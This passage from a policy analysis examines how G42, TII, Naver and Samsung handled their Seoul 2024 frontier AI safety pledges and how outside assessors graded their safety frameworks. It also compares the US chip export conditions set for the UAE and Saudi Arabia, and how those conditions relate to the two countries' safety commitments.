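Some of the companies subject to the Act like it as it is. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, described Korea's approach as a reference for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). The article praised Korea's use of guidance instead of punishment in the first year. The grace period lasts until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it, depending on market conditions and international standards.

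## The company pledge made in Seoul: G42, TII, Naver and Samsung

The Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics promised more in May 2024 than the AI Basic Act would later require of them. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to assess frontier models before release and to withhold any whose risks they could not reduce far enough. Two Abu Dhabi developers made the same promise: G42, an AI and cloud computing group, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which builds the Falcon language models.

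### What the pledge requires

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, contains eight numbered commitments. Most concern a safety framework that each company had to publish by the Paris summit of February 2025. In its framework, a company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced them. The company explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples. It also describes how it will choose safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard keeps the risks below the thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

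The pledge is much firmer than anything the governments signed that week, but each company judges its own compliance. It sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and nobody else has to confirm that a model stayed below them. The company may withhold commercially sensitive details, and it may change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons.

The commitments apply only to frontier models, which a definition at the end of the text limits to those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a literal reading, a company that trails the leaders has to publish a framework but may never own a model that the framework covers. Naver did not rely on this reading at first. In August 2024, it described its own HyperCLOVA X as "a frontier AI model" (Naver, 2024).

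A model can also fall outside the definition over time without becoming any safer. One that matched the leaders in 2024 would be far behind them in 2026, even if it could still help a novice make a pathogen.

### Why the hosts wanted Korean and Emirati names

The hosts promoted the pledge by emphasizing the range of regions the companies came from. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the regions in its title and singles out TII and the Chinese company Zhipu before naming the rest. Nine of the 16 companies were American, four came from Korea and the UAE, and Canada, France and China supplied one each. Without the Korean and Emirati companies, none would have come from the Middle East and only Zhipu would have come from Asia.

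There was also a practical reason to include companies from outside the United States. If only American developers accept a limit, people who want a less restricted model can get one elsewhere. Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said in the same press release that safety "cannot be achieved by the efforts of a single country or company alone". This practical argument is strongest for companies near the frontier and weakest for Samsung, whose framework covers only models that run on consumer devices.

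The companies had their own reasons for wanting to look trustworthy. Stickings noted in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* that Microsoft, which also signed, had invested $1.5 billion in G42 a month before the pledge. Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, linked the company's 2024 framework to its plan to sell "sovereign AI" (systems built around a country's own language and culture) on the global market. Both facts fit the access motive, with G42 gaining investment and Naver seeking customers, though neither rules out concern about risk.

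TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, put safety "at the core of the technology's development" and in the same statement committed the institute to open-sourcing its language models. These aims can conflict because TII cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after discovering a danger. The safety of TII's open models therefore depends almost entirely on assessing them before release.

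### Korea's second pledge

On the second day of the summit, Korea announced a broader promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The Korea Times (2024) lists 14 companies. Eight of them, including Naver and Samsung, had also made the Frontier commitments. Four of the other six were Korean: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. Neither of the Emirati developers, G42 and TII, took part.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*, the companies promised to cooperate with AI safety institutes and to make AI-generated content identifiable, for example with watermarks. Lee also spoke of training specialists and launching AI services for vulnerable people when announcing the pledge. Neither newspaper reported risk thresholds or a promise to withhold a model.

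This pledge gave Korea two things that the Frontier commitments could not: a company-signed text covering innovation and inclusion, the subjects Korea had added to the summit's agenda, and a place at the summit for most of the large Korean AI companies, including those with nothing close to a frontier model. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo made the commercial case for safety, calling it "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market".

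Samsung has since used the second pledge to describe its obligations more mildly. On its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, Samsung writes that it joined the Business Pledge in Seoul and fulfilled it in Paris, partly by announcing its AI Safety Framework. The page does not mention the Frontier commitments, although the requirement to publish a framework by the Paris summit came from them.

### What the four companies published

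G42 came closest to doing what the pledge describes. It published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit opened. G42's summary names two dangerous capabilities: helping to develop biological weapons and enabling automated cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the biological threshold. A model reaches it if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or could help design new weapons that do substantially more damage. This threshold is better designed than the pledge's definition of a frontier model because it depends on what the model can do, not on how it ranks against its rivals.

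As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 is supposed to strengthen two sets of safeguards, each with four levels. One set limits misuse. It starts with basic precautions, then adds real-time monitoring and filtering of users' prompts at the second level, and phased release and adversarial testing at the third. The other set protects the model's trained parameters from theft. At the lowest level, G42 may release the model openly, while the third level requires encryption and requires several people to be involved before anyone gets access. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported that the process starts with an internal risk analysis, with input from outside safety experts.

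G42 also set up a Frontier AI Governance Board for oversight. The four members named in G42's press release were its chief responsible AI officer, general counsel, and heads of technology risk and responsible AI. All were company officers, so any independent check had to come from outside the board. G42 promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments".

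The publicity made G42's framework look broader than it was. In Aletihad's version of the press release, the thresholds also cover "autonomous decision-making risks". But G42's own summary lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition, and METR counts only the biological and cyber threats.

Naver published its framework earlier, at least six months before the deadline. The August version (Naver, 2024) covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. Naver defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". It planned to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. For misuse, it sorted systems by their purpose and by how much they needed safeguards. If a system had a special purpose, such as one related to biochemical weapons, and a high need for safeguards, the instruction was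 "Do not deploy AI systems". The framework does not specify what result in a quarterly test would be too dangerous, so it lacks the thresholds that the pledge requires.

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers on-device AI, which runs on a phone or an appliance instead of in a data centre. Samsung describes testing models against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and having a team attack them to find weaknesses. If developers learn of a weakness, they might retrain the model or choose a safer one. The document sets no threshold for severe risk and no condition under which Samsung would cancel a release. This approach is reasonable for a small model on a phone, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Samsung promised in Seoul to set both the threshold and the condition.

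TII missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from late 2025, lists six signatories without a framework: TII, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu. METR's comparison of December 2025, ten months after the deadline, contains nothing from TII.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

Assessors have judged the same documents very differently because they measured different things. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked whether the 16 original signatories had kept all their promises by 10 February 2025. It found that ten had not. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

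METR instead lists nine elements that it considers common in such policies and records which ones each company's policy contains. G42's framework has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's 2024 framework has five. It lacks capability thresholds, protection for model weights, conditions for halting development, and a plan for testing a model's full capabilities. METR's method is the more lenient of the two. METR found all nine elements in Meta's framework, but the Midas Project named Meta among the companies that had fallen short.

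The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. G42 came third with 24 percent, and Naver scored 10 percent.

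The scores are low, but the standard is demanding. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 54 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which the thresholds in the pledge were meant to establish. The companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition.

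G42's framework can contain every METR element and still score 24 percent from SaferAI because METR checks whether a framework addresses a subject, while SaferAI grades how fully it does so. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave G42 25 percent on the criterion of having an executive responsible for risk because its framework mentions a similar role but does not describe it in detail.

| Company | Safety framework | Thresholds for severe risk | Condition for withholding a model | METR's nine elements | SaferAI score |
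|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | February 2025 | Biological and cyber | Yes | 9 | 24% |
| Naver | 2024; version 2.0 in July 2026 | None | In the 2024 text only | 5 (2024 text) | 10% (2024 text) |
| Samsung | On-device AI only | None | None | Not compared | Not scored |
| TII | None by December 2025 | None | None | Not compared | Not scored |

The two organisations that gave G42 good results also helped it write its framework, as G42 acknowledges. In SaferAI's case this is a conflict of interest, although Stelling and colleagues limit the room for favouritism by giving a quotation and a reason for every score. The larger problem is that advisers who know what assessors look for can help a client include it in its framework. Still, a pledge achieves something when it brings a company into contact with specialists in catastrophic risk, even if they later grade its framework.

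All these assessments judge what companies have written rather than what they do, a limit that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. A company that tests its models carefully could score badly because it never wrote its procedures down.

### Whether G42 and Naver did what they wrote

G42 kept one of its promises in October 2025 by publishing its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The report describes a process in which product teams assess risks before development and again before deployment, and a review committee can halt a project in extreme cases. Suppliers of AI systems must answer more than forty questions. When the report came out, 92 percent of full-time employees had taken a basic course on AI risks and responsible use.

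G42 had not yet carried out the external audits. Eight months after first promising outside reviews, it wrote, "We will conduct annual external governance audits". Other parts of the system were also new or unfinished. Its highest oversight body had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage". G42 had just set up its register of models and was still introducing its incident-reporting procedures.

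The report contains no result from a test against the biological or cyber threshold, and it names no model that G42 delayed, altered or restricted because of its framework. G42 does describe real evaluation work, including public leaderboards for Arabic language models and for clinical ones. These put it at level 3 for the quality of Arabic text and for medical safety, but do not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

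G42 may have run such tests and kept them private. The pledge allows a company to withhold information that would increase risk, and the details of a biological evaluation could do so. But G42 could have announced that an auditor had completed a review without revealing anything dangerous, and it had good reason to do so.

In early 2026, G42's *Publications* page still showed the October report as its most recent safety document, although the framework was a year old and its first annual review was due. That February, during the New Delhi summit, G42 and Credo AI (2026), an American company that sells AI governance software, announced a memorandum of understanding and said they would consider designing governance frameworks, risk-monitoring tools and training for policymakers. The announcement lists the Seoul pledge and the safety framework among G42's achievements but mentions no completed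 audit. It also credits G42 with taking part in the Bletchley Declaration, although that was a text for governments.

The pledge probably caused G42 to write its framework. G42 says its teams began the work after the Seoul summit, and they finished just before the deadline. An American investor might have wanted a similar document anyway, so the pledge may not be the only cause. Still, this is fairly good evidence of constraint at level 2. G42 has published no evidence that it handled a release differently, which would be level 5.

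Naver's case looks more like screening. It had adopted AI principles in 2021, attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 and built datasets for measuring bias in Korean. In April 2024, a month before the pledge, it held a public contest in which participants tried to make language models produce harmful output. Given this record, Naver might well have written a framework without the pledge, though perhaps not one about human disempowerment. The 2024 framework set out a plan, so it contains no results from quarterly tests, but its successor contains none either.

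That successor, Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), appeared on 7 July 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reported that Naver had shifted its focus from models to the services built on them, such as its AI shopping agent. Naver now classifies risks by whom they affect (users, the public or other participants in the AI service ecosystem) and by what is at stake (physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). The highest-risk services get an impact assessment before launch and continued evaluation afterwards.

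Naver's framework no longer has a separate category for loss of control, and it no longer includes the quarterly tests or the "do not deploy" rule. Naver will use its evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, but the framework does not specify what happens to a service that fails.

Naver gives sensible reasons for the change. Its services increasingly combine several models, some made by other companies, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. In March 2026 it created a dedicated AI Safety Center, a practical step that many signatories have not taken. But the pledge requires a company to explain changes in its approach, and Naver explains only what it added, not what it left out. The older rules may formally survive, because Naver still hosts a copy of the 2024 framework under the new centre's name. However, Version 2.0 calls that framework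 a "Beta", which suggests that Naver considers it superseded.

Korean law seems to have influenced the new version. Naver cites the AI Basic Act as one reason for the revision and takes the framework's most sensitive category, high-impact AI, directly from the Act. The new framework has no counterpart to the Act's frontier rules, which no Naver model is likely to trigger. Naver has apparently organised its safety work around the legal duties that apply to it, and its voluntary promise about extreme risks has become less prominent.

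### The leading companies loosen their promises

Like Naver, other developers have retreated from their pledges. In July 2026 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on a review of nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". The institute and its reviewers favour strong restrictions, so they may judge any loosening harshly, but readers can check the companies' published policies. Those policies change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May.

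These four companies are much more likely than G42 or Naver to build a model that crosses a danger threshold. If they no longer promise to stop there, the pledge's most demanding clause applies mainly to companies that will rarely need it. G42 could end up with a stricter promise on paper than its American suppliers and partners, with almost no effect on its own work. The change also weakens the reputational pressure on smaller signatories, because by 2026 a company without a pause rule stood out much less from the leaders it wanted to be compared with than it had in 2024.

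A company that published nothing has also faced little risk of a penalty from the pledge's sponsors. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records no removals. Its only recorded update, on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, added new signatories. Mistral, the French developer, also had no framework by late 2025, and it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Mistral told Axios in response that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. TII could make the same argument about Falcon, but both companies had signed a pledge that makes no exception for open models.

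## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: signatures alongside chip deals

G42 wrote the most complete safety framework of the Korean and Emirati companies that made the Seoul pledge. It also had a lot to gain from looking trustworthy, because it wanted very large numbers of American AI chips and officials in Washington thought it was too close to China. Saudi Arabia wanted the same chips, but no Saudi company made the Seoul pledge and the kingdom is not on the Paris list, so the two countries can be roughly compared. If safety signatures helped a country to buy chips, the UAE should have had an easier time buying them than Saudi Arabia.

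Both countries have the capital, land and cheap energy that data centres need, but neither makes advanced chips. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the United States extended its chip export controls to much of the Middle East. American companies then needed a government licence to ship their best AI chips to a buyer in either country. The table lists the safety texts, up to the Paris summit, alongside the chip and investment deals.

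| Date | Safety texts | Chips and investment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | The US extends its chip controls to much of the Middle East |
| November 2023 | Both countries endorse the Bletchley Declaration | |
| April 2024 | | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42 |
| May 2024 | G42 and TII make the Seoul pledge; both governments join the ministers' statement | |
| September 2024 | | The US approves chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE |
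| February 2025 | G42 publishes its framework; the UAE endorses the Paris statement, but Saudi Arabia is not on the list | |
| May 2025 | | Saudi Arabia launches Humain; the UAE and the US announce a campus in Abu Dhabi |
| November 2025 | | The US authorises up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain |
| July 2026 | | The US drops the licence requirement for the UAE government, G42 and eight American companies |
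| October 2026 | | Humain and Nvidia announce a plan for about 27,000 more chips |

Most signatures came shortly after one deal and shortly before another. The UAE, for example, joined the ministers in Seoul five weeks after Microsoft's investment and four months before the first export approval. The dates alone cannot show that signatures and deals were connected, or that either led to the other. The terms of the deals are more informative because they show what American officials cared about enough to request.

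### How G42 became an acceptable customer

American officials were worried about diversion, in which a buyer passes its chips on to a Chinese company or keeps them and rents their computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. G42 had worked with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, so it seemed to pose both risks.

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes how G42 cut these ties, partly before its agreement with Microsoft and partly afterwards. The company removed Huawei equipment, gave up its shares in Chinese technology companies, and promised to check its business partners against the American government's list of restricted parties. Chavez classes these steps as voluntary because no contract required them, but adds that geopolitics influenced the company's decisions.

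The break with China was less complete than it looked. The Chinese shares went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42. The state telecommunications company, e&, kept working with both Huawei and Microsoft. Removing the Huawei equipment addressed a real security concern, but moving the shares mostly changed which Emirati institution held them.

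Microsoft's investment in April 2024 came with a seat on G42's board and a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, although both governments had a say in the terms. The companies promised to obey American export law, raise their security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. G42 would identify its customers and turn away Chinese ones. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", which would physically and digitally isolate the chips and the models' trained parameters.

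A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. This makes the agreement far more enforceable than any summit text. But nobody has published it, so outsiders know its terms only from the companies and the press.

The first export approval followed in September 2024, and it relied on Microsoft more than on G42 to control the machines. Microsoft operates its own cloud inside data centres that G42 owns, under licence conditions that restrict access and use. G42's projects with other suppliers appear to fall outside the agreement, as do some that use Microsoft technology without Microsoft operating it.

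### The price of the Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 produced a much larger plan. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. Under the preliminary agreement that Chavez describes, the UAE might import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

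In return, the UAE accepted four kinds of condition.

The first was investment. The UAE committed to fund American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to a White House statement in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Read literally, this commitment would oblige the UAE to pay for another five gigawatts in the United States once the Abu Dhabi campus was finished. The UAE had separately promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years.

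Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a Commerce Department release that American companies would also run the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services throughout the region".

The UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, protect American technology from diversion and accept inspection. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, described a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved Emirati organisations would follow physical security and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments.

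In October 2025, after the campus had been announced, the two governments were still negotiating the detailed security conditions, and G42 had no licence to buy chips for its own machines. On 19 November, the United States allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

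The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips. On that estimate, 35,000 chips would supply 7 percent of what the first gigawatt needs, or 1.4 percent of what the whole campus needs. G42 would soon have to ask for more, so Washington kept most of its leverage after approving the sale.

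G42 then offered more monitoring than the published terms required. It is piloting the Common Operating Picture, a system that the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes as cryptographic tracking of every job run on G42's American chips. American partners could use it to check, in real time, that only authorised customers have access. Jacob Helberg, a senior official at the US State Department, welcomed it, calling it "a voluntary framework". The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the ambassador.

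Two months later the United States stopped requiring licences for the main buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows G42, its subsidiary Core42, eight American companies and Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or must apply to join the list of exempt buyers. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that every end user must be on the list, not just the purchaser, and that the ordinary restrictions on dangerous uses still apply.

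G42's exemption requires it and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, or the exemption lapses and they have to apply again. (Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, but the date in the rule is 6 April.) The rule does not define the phrase. If it means moving the company's legal home or ownership to the United States, G42 would be giving up something much more valuable than its freedom to buy Huawei equipment.

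The exemption also weakens American control, because the Commerce Department can impose new conditions on a shipment only through a licence. A former department official quoted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) said there would no longer be room for debate about such sales inside the administration.

### Humain and the Saudi licences

Saudi Arabia launched its national AI company, Humain, in May 2025, a year after the Seoul summit and during the same tour by Trump. Saudi Arabia also promised during the tour to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. Humain aims to handle 7 percent of the world's AI computing by 2030.

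Humain's first two large deals gave American companies very different amounts of control. Amazon's cloud division and Humain would together invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where Amazon runs the cloud. Nvidia would sell Humain 18,000 GB300 chips for data centres that Humain runs itself. Chavez considers the Nvidia deal the most independent of the Gulf projects in that study, because no American company operates the machines. As of October 2025, neither deal had a published assurance agreement like Microsoft's with G42, and Saudi Arabia had no government framework like the UAE's.

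The framework came in November, on the same day as the licence. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) reported that the two foreign ministers had signed a partnership built on the kingdom's land, energy and location. Their joint statement covers chip supply, data centre construction, training and investment. An editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, said a related memorandum gives the kingdom access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence".

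Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips a few hours before the United States authorised 35,000, about 6 percent of that number. Humain has also bought chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and these went into service for its customers in August 2026 (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group that the UAE joined in July, so it still depends on individual licences.

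### Chips that stay put, and models nobody has to test

Nearly every published condition concerns where the chips are, who can use them and who pays.

| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on Chinese technology and customers | In Microsoft's agreement with G42, and expected in later licences | Expected in licences |
| Physical and digital security | Audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments | Required by the November 2025 licence; details unpublished |
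| Reporting on the chips | Required by the November 2025 licence; G42 is also piloting its own tracking system | Required by the November 2025 licence; details unpublished |
| Investment in the US | $1.4 trillion promised, plus data centres to match the UAE's own | $600 billion promised |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | No published term | No published term |
| Conditions for withholding a model | No published term | No published term |

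A few phrases come close to addressing model safety. The UAE embassy lists "responsible AI" among the subjects of the Microsoft agreement but gives no further detail. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) mentions efforts "to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", which is also vague. Neither document names a dangerous capability or specifies what a developer should do after finding one.

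The two subjects do overlap in the protection of trained parameters. G42 and the other companies that made the Seoul pledge promised to guard the parameters of unreleased models against theft. The isolated vault that Microsoft considered would serve the same purpose. This protection contributes to safety because someone who steals a dangerous model can use it without the safeguards around the original. But a well-guarded model can still help an authorised customer do harm. The customer checks cover nationality and legal status, so somebody with no link to China or to a sanctioned organisation would pass.

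Unpublished terms might go further. The Middle East Institute's memo calls the requirements in the November licences a "vague mandate" and urges the Commerce Department to publish them, though mainly so that investors know what to expect. An unpublished safety clause is more plausible in Microsoft's 2024 agreement, negotiated under the Biden administration, than in anything signed after Trump took office. American officials described the conditions in public many times in 2025 and 2026, and they consistently focused on security and diversion.

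Congress has also been pressing for tighter control of chips. In November 2026, Hancock reported, senior members of both parties wanted to add bills such as the Chip Security Act to the annual defence policy law.

Chavez sees a gap here even from an American point of view, because once a Gulf company runs its own data centre, the United States can see little of how the company trains models or what they are for. Chavez also describes "drift", in which an operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then some cooling equipment, then another building. Each change is small enough to avoid a new review, so after a few years no American official has assessed the site as it now stands.

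The chips already authorised would be enough to matter. One GB300 chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. For 35,000 chips the calculation is:

35,000 × (2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

At that rate, G42 or Humain would need about 33 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which Schwab and colleagues stop counting a country as a middle power. Neither company is likely to devote every chip to one model for a month, since both have customers to serve, and they would also need the data and the researchers. But a lack of hardware would no longer prevent it. None of the published terms would require a safety test before such a model was released.

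The terms also don't cover what the two governments may do with AI at home. Both run large digital systems for watching or managing their populations, including Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye camera network and the Saudi platform Absher, through which male guardians have controlled women's travel. More computing power could extend such systems even if no chips leave either country.

### Whether signing helped them buy chips

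The strongest evidence against the market-access motive is that the United States approved the same number of chips for G42 and Humain on the same day in November 2025, on conditions it described in the same words. G42 had made the Seoul pledge, published a framework and issued a transparency report, while Humain had done none of these and Saudi Arabia had not endorsed the Paris statement. A Gulf company could evidently get a licence without the pledge, whatever the pledge was worth to G42.

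The comparison is limited because Humain did not exist when the hosts in Seoul were collecting signatures, so the United States was not overlooking a refusal to sign. Saudi Arabia had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, so the case cannot show how the United States would have treated a country that had signed nothing.

The UAE pulled ahead in July 2026. Explaining its reasons in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its place as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export controls. The department did not mention any summit declaration or company safety pledge. Its November 2025 statement did not mention them either, and referred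 instead to Trump's AI plan and the partnership agreements.

Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected another reason for the rule. In a statement reported by Freifeld, she said the Emirati royal behind G42 and the investment fund MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump cryptocurrency company, and complained that the administration was now favouring both firms. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment. The rule's stated reasons are strong enough to explain it without the cryptocurrency stake, but they may be incomplete.

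The UAE also leaves the safety signatures out when it promotes itself to Americans. Its embassy's page on why Americans can trust the country with their technology lists the Microsoft agreement, G42's tracking system and the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on secure supply chains that the UAE signed in January 2026. The page does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or G42's safety framework. If the UAE had signed those texts to win over Washington, it would surely mention them there, unless it had concluded that they no longer impressed anyone.

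The safety commitments may have counted for more in 2024. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and in September it approved the first chips for Microsoft's facility, four months after G42 made its pledge. American companies also had to decide whether G42 was a safe partner. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the company had spent more than two years building a record as "a reliable and trusted partner" to Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and others. G42 made the safety pledge during that period, and it fits that effort. But Microsoft invested before the pledge, and the known conditions of the September approval concern access and China. At most, the pledge helped G42's reputation with people who had already decided to deal with it.

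Three months before the campus deal, the UAE also endorsed the Paris statement, which the United States refused to endorse, so it was probably not signing purely to please Washington. It may have wanted to please France, which was then planning an AI campus with Emirati money.

The United States did obtain large concessions from G42, which replaced equipment, gave up investments, let Americans monitor how its chips are used and may have to become an American company. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call such an agreement deep, and Washington could enforce it by refusing licences. The chip deals also changed one part of deployment practice, namely who can use the models that run on these machines. So far the deals have changed G42's visible conduct more than the Seoul pledge has, though for reasons that have little to do with what the models can do.

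### Prestige, concern and rules at home

Both governments openly want to be seen as leaders in AI. The UAE appointed what its embassy calls the world's first AI minister in 2017 and later founded an AI university. The embassy describes the UAE's partnership with the United States as a "gold standard". Saudi Arabia treats AI as part of Vision 2030, its plan to reduce its dependence on oil, and has held a global AI summit in Riyadh. At a technology conference there in 2025, Mohammed Alotaibi mentioned a Saudi goal of building artificial general intelligence by 2050, meaning a system about as capable as people across most tasks.

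Attending the Bletchley summit suited these ambitions well. The UAE and Saudi Arabia joined the United States and China at a small meeting on the most advanced AI systems, and they gave up nothing by endorsing the declaration. Their national strategies predated the summits and would have gone ahead without them.

Concern about severe risks is less evident. The main Saudi body is the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which a royal order created in 2019. SDAIA issued seven AI ethics principles in September 2023, two months before Bletchley, so the summit cannot have prompted them. They cover fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. SDAIA also sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, much as the European Union does, and says systems at the highest level should not be allowed.

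These rules are voluntary, and they classify systems by how people use them. A developer following them would check whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly or whether a chatbot leaks personal data. The principles do not cover whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a biological weapon, and they set no threshold at which its developer should stop. SDAIA's later guidelines on generative AI advise officials and the public on using such tools. The principles and the guidelines both belong at level 2, the published document.

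SDAIA does have binding powers over personal data. It enforces a data-protection law and can fine an organisation up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) for breaking it. The law applies to AI developers that train on people's data, as it does to banks and hospitals, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model.

The UAE has chosen not to pass a general AI law for now, largely to avoid discouraging investors. In mid-2024, shortly after the Seoul summit, it published a charter for developing and using AI, with twelve principles that include safety and human oversight. The summit may have influenced the charter, although many governments were publishing similar lists by then. Dubai's financial free zone has binding rules for AI systems that process personal data, but they apply only inside the zone.

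Neither country was a founding member of the Network in 2024, and neither appears to have opened an AI safety institute since. Neither seems to have a law requiring developers of domestic models, including Falcon, Jais, K2 Think and ALLaM, to assess severe risks before release. The closest thing to such a requirement in either country is G42's own framework, which G42 can change. TII, a fellow signatory controlled by the Abu Dhabi government, had published no framework by the end of 2025. The government could have told TII to write one if it had been worried about frontier risk.

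### Between Washington and Beijing

Some scholars explain Gulf policy on AI with the realist theory of international relations, in which states look after their own power because no higher authority will protect them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia cannot match the United States and China in chips or models, but they can make themselves hard to do without by supplying money, electricity and sites for data centres. On this reading, they lean towards the United States because it has the best technology, and keep some ties with China in case that changes.

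Saudi behaviour fits this description quite well. Saudi funds have kept investing in Chinese AI companies, and Huawei announced a $400 million investment in cloud services in the kingdom in 2023. The UAE disputes the description. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said of its commitment to American technology. G42's conduct since 2023 supports his claim up to a point, but e&'s continuing work with Huawei and the shares that went to Lunate suggest that the country as a whole has been less exclusively aligned with the United States than G42 has.

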